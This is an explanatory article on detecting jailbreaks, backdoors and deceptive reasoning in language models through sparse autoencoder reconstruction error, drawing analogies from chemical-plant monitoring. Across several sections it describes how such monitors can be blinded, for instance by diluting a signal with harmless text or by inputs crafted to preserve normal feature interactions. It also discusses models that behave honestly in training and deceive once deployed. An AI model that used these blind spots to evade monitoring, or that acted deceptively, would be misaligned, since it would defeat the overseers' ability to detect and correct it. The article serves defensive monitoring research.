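# Detecting anomalous internal states in language models with dictionary reconstruction error

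## What is dictionary reconstruction error, and what could it reveal?

Dictionary reconstruction error measures how much a language model's internal state differs from a copy made by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small auxiliary network that breaks the model's internal state at a given word into a short list of learned patterns, then adds the patterns back together to approximate the original. Researchers built SAEs for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. For that purpose the error is mostly a nuisance, because it is the part of the internal state that the SAE failed to explain.

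The same error might be useful to an operator monitoring a model in use. If the autoencoder learned its patterns from ordinary text, a state it reconstructs poorly may be one that ordinary text does not produce. A user may have bypassed the model's safety training, a hidden trigger may have activated behaviour nobody saw in testing, or the model may be lying. The error could also have a harmless cause, such as Welsh text when the autoencoder's training data contained little Welsh.

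### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies three mid-sized open models whose activations each contain fewer than 5,000 numbers.

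Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not replace the activation; they add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, write the running total after layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention part mostly moves information between tokens and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms information at a single token. The running total is the residual stream. Unroll the sum and the residual stream at any layer turns out to be the token's starting vector plus everything that every earlier component has written there. This makes it an attractive place to put a monitor, since later layers have nowhere else to get their input. A monitor at layer 12 still misses whatever layers 13 and up go on to compute.

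According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, which is a fixed pattern across all the entries, present to a greater or lesser degree. Individual entries mostly don't correspond to single concepts, because a neuron tends to respond to several unrelated ones. Projecting an activation onto a concept's direction gives the strength of the concept, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Under the related superposition hypothesis, a model stores many more concepts than its activation has entries. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 exactly perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and the slight overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are active at once.

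Neither hypothesis is proven. Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings, and they list representations that do not fit it. Engels and colleagues describe concepts that models represent as circles. This matters for a monitor because anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few directions will end up in the error, whether or not it is suspicious.

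### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder turns both hypotheses into a procedure. Engels and colleagues give it in a compact form. Take an activation x with d entries. An encoder maps it to a code f with m entries, where m is much larger than d:

f = σ(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, the two b terms are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of the code is the strength of one feature, and the number of non-zero entries is the feature count, or L0. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

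x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, and each column is one feature's direction. So x̂ is a weighted sum of the few directions with nonzero strengths, plus an offset. The reconstruction error is the vector x − x̂, and papers usually report its squared length, ‖x − x̂‖².

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss small, on average, over activations from a large body of text. In the standard version, as Barez and colleagues give it, the loss is

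‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

that is, the squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it weighs. Penalising the feature count directly would be more natural, but the count changes only in jumps, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. The designers also usually hold each column of the dictionary to length one. Otherwise training could shrink all the strengths, stretch the columns to compensate, and collect a lower penalty without using any fewer features.

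Sparsity, which limits the autoencoder to a few features at a time, also makes the error informative for monitoring. Without that limit, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could usually rebuild any vector, and the error would be close to zero on both ordinary text and attacks.

Suppose activations have three entries and the dictionary has only two features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with no offsets and no penalty. The activation (3, 4, 2) gets the code (3, 4), which the decoder turns back into (3, 4, 0). The error vector is (0, 0, 2), and its squared length is 4. The activation's squared length is 9 + 16 + 4 = 29, so the reconstruction loses about 14% of it.

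Real dictionaries rarely fail in this way, because they have spare directions. Their errors depend partly on σ. The original choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Combined with the penalty, this means the loss is lowest when each strength is slightly too small. For one feature along an axis, with a true strength of 3 and λ = 1, the loss (3 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 2.5. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, with no penalty term. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. It penalises the number of active features, using a mathematical workaround to make that penalty trainable.

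| Dictionary and rule | (3, 4, 2) rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two axes, ReLU, no penalty | (3, 4, 0) | 4 |
| Three axes, ReLU, λ = 1 | (2.5, 3.5, 1.5) | 0.75 |
| Three axes, TopK with k = 2 | (3, 4, 0) | 4 |
| Three axes, JumpReLU with all thresholds at 2.5 | (3, 4, 0) | 4 |

An error of 4 can thus come from a direction the dictionary lacks, a limit on the number of active features, or a feature that was present but below the activation threshold. Only a missing direction suggests something new, and the squared error alone does not distinguish it from the other causes. The dictionary's design also determines which other signals are available. A TopK dictionary uses k features on every input, so the number of active features cannot rise on an unusual one. Among the public dictionaries that many experiments use, Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, which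 lets this number vary, while Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK.

### What a monitor has to catch

Three threats recur in this literature. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code unless a certain phrase is in the prompt. Deceptive reasoning is internal computation that reaches one answer or plan and then produces text that will lead the reader to believe in another. A text filter has some chance of detecting a jailbreak because the anomaly is in the prompt. A backdoor trigger may look ordinary. Deceptive reasoning may have no counterpart in the input at all, which is a major reason to look inside the model.

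When developers have examples of the threat, the simplest tool is a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on activations labelled harmful or harmless. Reconstruction error might help when they have no such examples. It is a form of one-class detection, in which developers fit a detector only to ordinary reference data. The detector gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the input resembles that data.

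The usual measure of a detector's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random anomalous input scores above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a detector gives three ordinary prompts the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two jailbreaks the scores 3 and 5. The jailbreak scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. To use the detector, however, an operator has to pick a threshold. A threshold of 3.5 catches one of the two jailbreaks but also stops one of the three ordinary prompts, a false-positive rate of 33%. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one would perform in use.

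### Flagging an unusual process without understanding it

Interpretability researchers already read dictionary features directly, which could in principle replace anomaly scores, but the work is slow. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, with features for things like distress or a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. It also reports that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" ones about syntax or particular words. One remedy being tested there averages the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the dictionary, so that each turn yields one code instead of one per token, though someone still has to interpret that code.

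Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model produces an output for an abnormal reason, without having to interpret that reason. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting at information that a model holds but does not put into its output. Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, with a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. On a reference set of normal days, the model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there. On a new day, it makes the same prediction because a robber has left a fake. If we had an account of the normal reason for that prediction, we could check whether it still applies and raise an alarm if it does not, without working out what the robber did.

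More exactly, Christiano's proposal concerns a measurable property f of the model's output, whose value varies around an average on the reference data. The goal is to determine how much of f's deviation from that average on a new input comes from the same causes that produced the variation on the reference data, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas Christiano wants to detect when the model handles an input in an unusual way. The two can give different results, since a model may treat a bizarre input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. One test case for language models is a character in a story who gets a factual question wrong. The text can be the same whether the model lacks the fact or has it and also represents the character as ignorant or lying.

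Christiano was concerned with deception, where a model predicts accurately throughout training because accuracy serves some other goal of its own, then begins to give false predictions in use. One can object that such a model does everything for the same reason, so there is no unusual reason to detect. Christiano replies that the cause of variation in its outputs is different. In training, the model's honest policy stays fixed and its outputs change only because its beliefs about the world change, whereas in use they change because its strategy does. This reply works only if the strategic part of the computation stayed constant on the reference data. If the reference data already contain strategic answers that nobody caught, the detector treats those answers as normal.

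However, nobody had a workable definition of a "reason", as ARC acknowledged. ARC worked on formalising explanations of neural networks, with backdoor detection as the cleanest test, where the defender has the backdoored model and the suspicious input and must decide only whether the backdoor is active. A more practical branch of the field, set out in the forum post *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, still aims to flag outputs with unusual reasons but does not require a principled account of what a reason is. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, instead hypothesise that when a model behaves anomalously, its internals will be statistical outliers compared with its normal internals. In the stricter of their two settings, they fit detectors to trusted data alone, score new inputs, and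 report the AUROC.

Reconstruction error is the same kind of substitute and has the same weakness. It measures how poorly a dictionary reconstructs an activation. A harmless prompt on a rare subject may produce unusual activations that the model processes normally. A model may also misbehave even when each of its activations looks ordinary on its own.

### Can a dictionary register what it never learned?

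A more specific objection is that a dictionary may be the wrong tool. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a dataset, so it will have a feature for an anomaly only if the anomaly was in that dataset, in which case it was hardly new. It will have no feature for something truly new, such as a backdoor that has never fired. On this view, dictionary learning is close to the worst possible basis for anomaly detection, and it would be better to learn features without any dataset, for instance by sampling random activations and estimating which of them the model treats as familiar. None of the work discussed here provides such a method.

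If an activation contains a component that the dictionary cannot express, that component ends up in the reconstruction error. The error should therefore jump on exactly those inputs where the model uses a feature that the dictionary's training data never activated. This is the whole argument for using reconstruction error as an alarm, and it is sound but limited.

How much a new concept raises the error depends on its direction relative to the dictionary's features. For example, the two-axis dictionary perfectly rebuilds an ordinary activation of (3, 4, 0). Suppose the model adds a new concept with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and strength 5. This contributes (3, 0, 4) and makes the activation (6, 4, 4), which the dictionary rebuilds as (6, 4, 0). The squared error is 16, although the squared length of the new component is 25, because the first feature absorbs the rest by firing at 6 instead of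 3. If the new direction had been (0.6, 0.8, 0), the error would have been zero. The more of a new concept the existing features can reconstruct, the less it adds to the error, and a real dictionary has many thousands of features that could reconstruct parts of it. Ordinary inputs can also produce high error, and Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly have trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones. It is also unclear whether sparsity helps here, or whether a plain autoencoder with a narrow middle layer would work as well.

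Detection also depends on what the dictionary's training data left out. The Anthropic researchers trained theirs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. Real users try to jailbreak chatbots, so a dictionary trained on this data quite possibly has features for jailbreaks and will reconstruct a jailbroken state accurately. That would be good for interpretability, but an alarm that relies on poor reconstruction could miss the jailbreak, and this problem gets worse as dictionaries improve.

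A developer can also detect anomalies by letting the dictionary learn features for them. Suppose the developer has some trusted data, free of anomalies, and a larger set of untrusted data that may contain them. The developer can train the dictionary on both sets, then check which features fire on the trusted data. In the toy case, a dictionary with the third axis reconstructs (3, 4, 2) with zero error, but if every trusted activation has a zero in third place, the third feature has never fired on trusted data. Johnston and colleagues tried a score of this type, counting how many of the features active on a test input had never been active in the trusted set, though they took their dictionary from the base model and did not train it on the untrusted data. This unseen-feature count does not require reconstruction to fail. It does require the anomaly to occur often enough in the untrusted data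 for the dictionary to learn a feature for it, which a backdoor that triggers only once would not. The count also depends on the random start of training, since Barez and colleagues report that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features.

The remaining option is to keep a dictionary trained only on normal data and look for unusual combinations of familiar features. Suppose the first two features never fire together on trusted data, so activations look like (3, 0, 0) or (0, 4, 0). Then (3, 4, 0) has no reconstruction error and no unseen feature, but it is unlike anything in the reference set. This approach seems best suited to jailbreaks, which often put a forbidden request in a harmless frame, with each part common on its own. A more ambitious version would trace how features influence one another from layer to layer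 and flag inputs where those interactions differ from the usual ones, which comes closer to what Christiano meant by a reason. No one knows whether it would hold up against an attacker who designs inputs to preserve the usual interactions.

Feature combinations also have a weakness, which Barez and colleagues call feature absorption. A general feature, such as one for words that begin with S, may not fire on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" includes part of its direction. Which features fire together therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model, so a detector built on these patterns may flag artifacts of the dictionary.

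The options call for different measurements, and a success for one is not necessarily a success for another. Reconstruction error measures the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Counts of unseen features and unusual feature combinations are based on the features the dictionary does use, so they can detect an anomaly even when the error is zero. Many of the best-known detectors use no dictionary. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a raw activation lies from the reference average, scaled by the spread of the reference data in each direction. A high AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on a backdoor is evidence that the backdoor changes the activations, but not that a dictionary would fail to reconstruct them.

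## How is reconstruction error turned into an alarm score?

Chemical engineers have an established way to monitor systems with too many measurements to check one by one. A plant may record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates every few seconds, and most of them move together because they share a few underlying causes. Engineers fit a statistical model to readings from normal operation, then compute two numbers for each new reading. The first measures how far the reading is from normal within the patterns the statistical model has learned, and the second measures how much of the reading it fails to reproduce. Researchers can use a dictionary to compute the same two numbers for a language model's activations, with some complications.

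### Two numbers for a chemical plant

Separate limits on each sensor are not enough to detect every anomaly. Kourti and MacGregor (1995), in *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods*, illustrate this with two quality measurements that have a correlation of 0.8. A customer complained about one lot even though both measurements were within their limits. The same customer liked other lots whose measurements were much further from target. The problem with the bad lot was the relationship between its two measurements.

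The usual model for such relationships is principal component analysis (PCA). The engineer first standardises each sensor, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, to get a reading z. PCA finds the direction in which normal readings vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most after that, and so on. The score of a reading on direction pᵢ is tᵢ = pᵢ · z, and vᵢ is the variance of that score on normal data. The engineer keeps only the leading A directions and rebuilds the reading as ẑ = t₁p₁ + … + t_A p_A. The two numbers are then

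T² = t₁²/v₁ + … + t_A²/v_A

SPE = ‖z − ẑ‖²

Hotelling's T² measures how far a reading is from normal within the reconstruction model, in units of the usual spread. The squared prediction error (SPE, also written Q) is the squared distance between the reading and the model's reconstruction of it.

With two standardised sensors and a correlation of 0.8, the main direction is (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.8, and the other direction is (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.2. If the engineer keeps only the main direction, a reading of (2, 2) has a T² of 8/1.8, or about 4.4, and an SPE of zero, while a reading of (1.5, −1.5) has a T² of zero and an SPE of 4.5. The second reading is closer to target on both sensors but much more unusual, because its SPE is 22.5 times the normal average of 0.2.

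*Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar, 2026) describes two phases of monitoring. In Phase I, engineers collect clean observations of normal operation and use them to fit the model and its limits. In Phase II, they compare new observations with those limits. Forcina and colleagues also split the Phase I data, fitting the model on one part and the limits on the other, because a model reproduces its training data better than it reproduces new data, so limits based on the training data would be too tight. Kourti and MacGregor call the choice of reference data critical and exclude any period containing the kind of event they want to detect.

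In *OperAItor*, for example, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) test language models as operators of a simulated acetone plant. Their monitor reads 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight automatic controllers. The outputs matter because a controller may be compensating for a fault that the measurements don't yet show. They fitted PCA to 3,040 samples of normal operation, deliberately including disturbances and periods of reduced throughput, and kept 23 directions, which account for 95.6% of the variance.

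Kourti and MacGregor recommend plotting both SPE and T². In their simulation of a polyethylene reactor, deposits gradually foul one section. They monitored it with partial least squares, a relative of PCA that also uses data on product quality. SPE crossed its limit soon after the fouling began, and T² crossed its limit later. *Toward a Better Monitoring Statistic for Profile Monitoring via Variational Autoencoders* (2019) extends both statistics to deep autoencoders and reports that the one based on reconstruction was typically much more effective. This is only mildly encouraging for dictionary reconstruction error. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a few dimensions, which makes unfamiliar inputs hard to rebuild, but a sparse dictionary has far more directions than the activation has entries, so it may rebuild them more easily.

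### The same two numbers for a dictionary

An autoencoder is formally close to PCA. *Position* (2025), an article on the uses of sparse autoencoders, notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction loss when the encoder and decoder are both linear. In a sparse autoencoder, feature strengths replace the scores tᵢ, and the squared reconstruction error replaces the SPE. Process engineers have tried dictionaries too. In *Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis of industrial alkaline water electrolyzer process*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built a fault detector for hydrogen production around a sparse dictionary, partly because PCA discards structure in the data and may miss small faults.

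Suppose the two features in the earlier toy dictionary, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), have uncorrelated strengths on reference data, with means of 3 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. The activation (3, 4, 2) has average strengths, so its T² is zero, but its squared error is 4. The activation (30, 0, 0) has no error and a T² of 27²/1 + 4²/4 = 733.

A monitor that used only reconstruction error would not flag (30, 0, 0), in which a familiar feature is ten times its usual strength. A jailbreak might produce a state like this by pushing an ordinary role-play feature to an extreme. If the monitor used only feature strengths, it would miss (3, 4, 2), and so would also miss a backdoor that writes in a direction the dictionary lacks.

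The same two phases apply with a dictionary, but there are three sets of data to keep separate: the text used to train the dictionary, the trusted reference data used to compute averages and spreads, and the calibration data used to set the alarm threshold. An operator who downloads a public dictionary controls only the reference and calibration data. A jailbreak that the dictionary reconstructs well may still use features that are unusual compared with clean reference data.

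### Where the analogy weakens

Because PCA's directions are perpendicular, a reading has exactly one set of scores, and on the data that fitted the model those scores are uncorrelated with what is left over. A sparse dictionary has neither property. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley et al., 2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 features on activations with 512 entries, so many directions have to overlap. If the feature (0.6, 0.8, 0) is added to the toy dictionary, the activation (3, 4, 0) can be coded with zero error either as 3 and 4 on the two axes or as 5 on the new feature alone. A T² computed on the strengths could be very different depending on which code the encoder produces.

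A sparsity penalty also leaves a small error along each active feature, as the earlier table shows. Unlike in PCA, the error can therefore change when different familiar features are active, even if the activation contains nothing new. So an operator shouldn't treat simultaneous rises in the two numbers as independent confirmation.

Limits on T² from statistical theory assume roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, but even data from a simulated plant can depart from this. In Vyas and Mercangöz's work, the theoretical 99% limit was 42.1, whereas the 99th percentile of T² on normal operating data was 67.9, so the theoretical limit would have raised false alarms on more than 1% of normal samples.

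Feature strengths are much further from Gaussian. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a dictionary's code as a sparse, non-negative vector, and it counts a feature as "dense" if it is active more than a tenth of the time. Most features are silent on almost every token. Take a feature that fires on a share p of tokens, always at strength a. Its average is pa and its variance is p(1 − p)a². When it fires, it contributes

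(a − pa)² / (p(1 − p)a²) = (1 − p)/p

to the squared distance. For a feature that fires on one token in a thousand, that is 999, whereas a Gaussian measurement three standard deviations from its average contributes 9. The feature has done nothing unusual. It has fired at its only strength, as it does once in every thousand tokens. Dividing by the variance thus turns a T² on sparse features largely into a measure of how rare the active features are. That could still be useful, but it is a different quantity from the one plant engineers plot.

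### The scores in general use

The simplest score is the squared error ‖e‖², where e = x − x̂. It tends to be larger for longer activations because there is more to reconstruct, so a common alternative is to divide it by the activation's squared length, giving ‖e‖²/‖x‖². This makes activations of different sizes comparable, but the score can't detect an anomaly that scales up the whole activation. For example, (30, 40, 20) loses the same 14% of its squared length as (3, 4, 2).

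Neither version takes account of where the dictionary normally fails. Suppose ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An error of 10 in the noisy direction is routine and adds 100 to the squared error. An error of 2 in the quiet direction is four standard deviations out and adds only 4. The weighted error corrects for this:

weighted error = e₁²/w₁ + … + e_d²/w_d

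where eⱼ is the error along direction j, measured from its reference average, and wⱼ is its variance on reference data. The routine error now contributes 1 and the unusual one 16.

Kourti and MacGregor explain a drawback of weighting in the full T², which keeps every direction. The directions with the least variance are mostly noise, and when deviations are divided by these tiny variances, even slight ones of no practical importance can set off the alarm. A language-model monitor with thousands of directions would have many of these low-variance directions.

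The Mahalanobis distance applies the same scaling to the whole activation. If μ is the reference average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of entries varies together, its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For PCA, Kourti and MacGregor show that the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is exactly the T² of the kept directions plus the weighted error in the discarded ones. The Mahalanobis distance on raw activations therefore already combines both parts without a dictionary. Johnston and colleagues also tried a version restricted to the top principal components, which is the T² that plant engineers use.

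The table below completes the toy case under the assumption that the third entry has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 across reference activations and is uncorrelated with the other entries.

| Activation | Squared error | Share of squared length | Weighted error | T² on features | D² on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 2) | 4 | 14% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| (30, 40, 20) | 400 | 14% | 1,600 | 1,053 | 2,653 |
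| (30, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 733 | 733 |

The full covariance matrix is hard to estimate. An activation with 4,096 entries needs more than 4,096 reference activations before Σ can be inverted at all. Applied to feature strengths, the problem is worse: the public dictionary that Suresh and colleagues use for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features, and therefore more than two billion pairs. Johnston and colleagues instead use the diagonal form on dictionary features, which treats each feature as independent:

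D²_diag = (f₁ − μ₁)²/v₁ + … + (f_m − μ_m)²/v_m

where μᵢ and vᵢ are now the average and variance of feature i's strength.

The diagonal form cannot detect unusual combinations. In the earlier example, the reference activations are either (3, 0, 0) or (0, 4, 0), in equal numbers, so the average strengths are 1.5 and 2 and the variances are 2.25 and 4. The new combination (3, 4, 0) gets a diagonal score of 1 + 1 = 2, the same as every reference activation.

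Two further scores count the active features and ignore how strongly each one activates. The feature count relies on the assumption that normal samples can be reconstructed from a few building blocks, while anomalies need many. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) sets out this assumption for sparse reconstruction in general. Suresh and colleagues treat a high count and a high error as separate signs that an input is unfamiliar, since either can occur without the other. They leave out TopK dictionaries, in which the count is fixed.

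The unseen-feature count is the number of active features that never fired on the reference data, so it depends heavily on the size of the reference set. If tokens are independent, a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 reference tokens, but it will almost certainly appear in a million. With a small reference set, the count will be high on any ordinary prompt about a rare subject.

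An operator can use both numbers by raising an alarm when either is too high, as Vyas and Mercangöz do, but then either one can cause a false alarm. The alternative is to merge them into one score. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) does this for heating and ventilation sensors, to avoid cases where T² and SPE disagree. The "energy score" of Suresh and colleagues adds reconstruction error to a term for surprising features. Merging requires choosing weights, and the merged score no longer shows which part was abnormal.

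### From tokens to a whole prompt

Every score so far applies to one token at one layer. A 200-token prompt produces 200 scores at each layer, but an operator usually has to make one decision about the whole prompt.

Averaging the error over tokens is the steadiest option. Plant engineers also use averages. For example, *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) averages T² and Q over time to get one number per run. However, averaging dilutes a large error on a single token. If 199 tokens have a squared error of 4 and one has 100, the mean is only 4.48. An attacker could dilute the signal further by adding harmless text.

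An average also discards the spread of the scores. In *A warping function-based control chart for detecting distributional changes in damage-sensitive features*, a study of structural damage in bridges, Chen, Chen and Lei (2026) simulated a series of measurements whose distribution changed shape halfway through. Charts of the group means and group standard deviations both stayed within their limits, so neither detected the change.

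The maximum preserves the single error of 100, but it rises with prompt length. If 1% of ordinary tokens exceed some limit, and tokens are independent, then 18% of ordinary 20-token prompts and 87% of 200-token prompts contain at least one such token. The true figures will differ because neighbouring tokens share context and so are not independent. Closely spaced readings in industrial processes are also correlated, and Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner (2025) warn in *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart* that ignoring this correlation can produce many false alarms. A limit on the maximum should therefore be set using whole prompts of similar length, not a pool of separate tokens.

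Counting exceedances reduces false alarms but can miss brief anomalies. Kourti and MacGregor monitored batches from an industrial process at 375 points in time. In a good batch, 15 points (4%) exceeded the 95% limit on SPE, about as many as expected by chance. In a batch that the company had classed as bad, 215 points (57%) did. An alarm triggered by any single exceedance would have gone off in both batches. Vyas and Mercangöz require three consecutive samples over the limit, and other charts accumulate evidence over longer periods. Both approaches work best on faults that persist, such as a jailbreak that alters the model's state for a whole reply. They work less well on a backdoor trigger that affects the state at only one token.

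A last-token score uses only the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. Attention can bring in information from every earlier token, so this activation may summarise how the model interprets the request. The score also doesn't depend directly on prompt length. It misses any information the model did not carry forward to that token, and everything that happens during the reply.

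Anthropic is testing a method that averages the residual stream over a turn before applying the dictionary, which is not equivalent to averaging the scores. For example, the activations (3, 4, 2) and (3, 4, −2) each have a squared error of 4 under the two-axis dictionary, but their average, (3, 4, 0), has an error of zero. Suresh and colleagues pool differently, by counting the distinct features that fire anywhere in the input. This count grows with length, so it is only informative when comparing texts of similar length. Their main test avoids the problem by adding typing errors that leave the length unchanged.

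### From one layer to many

Each layer needs its own dictionary and produces its own scores, typically on different scales. Adding up squared errors from several layers therefore mostly measures the layer with the largest activations. To correct for this, operators usually standardize each layer's score, using that layer's average and spread on reference data, before combining the scores.

Choosing one layer is simpler but risky, because the most informative layer can depend on the anomaly. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they compared the feature activations of image classifiers with their class averages. Corrupted images and textures stood out most in earlier layers, while some other unfamiliar images stood out most in the final layer. Averaging over layers improved their score on every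 dataset, but adding layers sometimes made a score related to the Mahalanobis distance perform worse.

Johnston and colleagues report a similar trade-off for language models, using the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer unreliably for certain named characters. On modular arithmetic, single layers averaged an AUROC of 0.867. Pooling the layers raised it to 0.964, but layer 10 alone reached 1.000. Developers of a one-class detector have no anomalies to help them pick the best layer, so pooling is the safer default. Neither experiment tested reconstruction error, and its best layer could be different.

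Pooling over layers also hides where an anomaly began. When Kourti and MacGregor gave each zone of their simulated reactor its own charts, fouling in zone 1 raised alarms there and none in zone 2. Layers are less separate than reactor zones, because what one layer writes into the residual stream usually remains for later ones, but the earliest layer to exceed its limit would still suggest where the anomaly began. Separate scores for each layer still don't capture how the features change from one layer to the next. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses those changes to detect requests outside a model's intended domain.

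### Tracing an alarm to its source

When a chart crosses its limit, plant engineers draw a contribution plot, which splits the score into one part per sensor. SPE is already a sum over sensors, so sensor j's part is just (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)². In the fouled reactor, the largest contributions came from the temperatures of the mixture leaving zone 1 and of that zone's coolant. Together they suggested a heat-transfer problem, which could lead an operator to suspect fouling. Kourti and MacGregor say the plots greatly narrow the search for the cause but do not establish it.

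*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes a rule that goes further, attributing the fault to the sensor that contributes most to the error. The two-sensor example shows how this can fail. Suppose one sensor breaks and reads 3 while the other correctly reads 0. PCA reconstructs (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5), leaving an error of (1.5, −1.5). Each sensor contributes 2.25 to the squared error, so the rule cannot identify the broken one. Some variables also contribute more than others in normal operation, so Forcina and colleagues give each contribution its own limit.

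For a dictionary, the plot is most useful for scores computed from features. Each term of the diagonal distance and each unit of the unseen-feature count comes from one feature, so an analyst can list the features behind an alarm, look up the texts that usually activate them, and find the tokens where they fired. For example, an analyst could investigate why a role-play feature fired at ten times its normal strength. Overlapping features can split a contribution to the score or shift it from one feature to another, much as happened with the two sensors.

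Reconstruction error is harder to trace. It can be broken down by activation entry, but single entries rarely correspond to concepts, so a list of the entries with the largest errors would explain little. An analyst can still see which tokens had large errors and compare the error vector with directions whose meaning is known. If the error comes from an unlabelled direction, the analyst can tell where in the text the anomaly occurred but not what it was.

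## Why do ordinary inputs also reconstruct badly?

Reconstruction error would make an easy alarm if it stayed near zero on ordinary text, but dictionaries lose a good deal of every activation. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that dictionaries of different sizes fail to explain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the curve as

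unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of features. This works out at about 31% for 16,384 features and 25% for 131,072. The constant implies that nearly 19% would remain however large the dictionary became, although the review cautions that this is an extrapolation and not a proven floor. Recent dictionaries also leave a lot unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own for a range of open models, with 64 active features per token. Setting aside one dominant direction, the dictionaries missed 12% to 33% of the variance.

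An alarm therefore has to detect extra error on top of a large background. This background depends heavily on what the model is processing, so an operator can't just measure its spread and set a limit above it, as they could with random noise.

### A simple probe predicts most of the error

Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and ran them through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations, and reconstructed these with the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. On 150,000 of the activations they fitted a linear probe, which predicts the squared error from a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

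predicted ‖e‖² = a · x + c

On the other 97,000, the probe explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared error, which is the paper's headline range. But the share was low in the first few layers, rose to between 80% and 95%, and dropped steeply in the last few.

A weighted sum of an activation's entries can predict the squared length of its error when a missing feature is either off or on at a fixed strength. In the toy case, the dictionary lacks the third axis. Suppose the third entry of ordinary activations is always 0 or 2. The squared error is then 0 or 4, which is always twice that entry, so the weights (0, 0, 2) predict it perfectly. If the strength varies between 1, 2 and 3, the squared error is 1, 4 or 9, and a straight line fits only roughly. Engels and colleagues suggest that real errors are predictable for this reason, since they consist largely of features the dictionary has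 not learned, which are nearly perpendicular and seldom active together.

Token identity, feature count, the activation's norm and the model's own prediction loss all predicted reconstruction error much less well than the full activation did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did best. A raw threshold on reconstruction error in an early layer therefore partly detects particular words. In later layers it partly detects contexts that use features the dictionary lacks, and most of those contexts are harmless.

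Adding a second, larger dictionary would not give the operator an independent check. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger dictionary's squared error on each token well by multiplying a small dictionary's error on the same token by a single constant. The predictions got worse as the difference in size grew, but remained good overall. A legal contract that raises a false alarm with one dictionary will probably raise one with the other.

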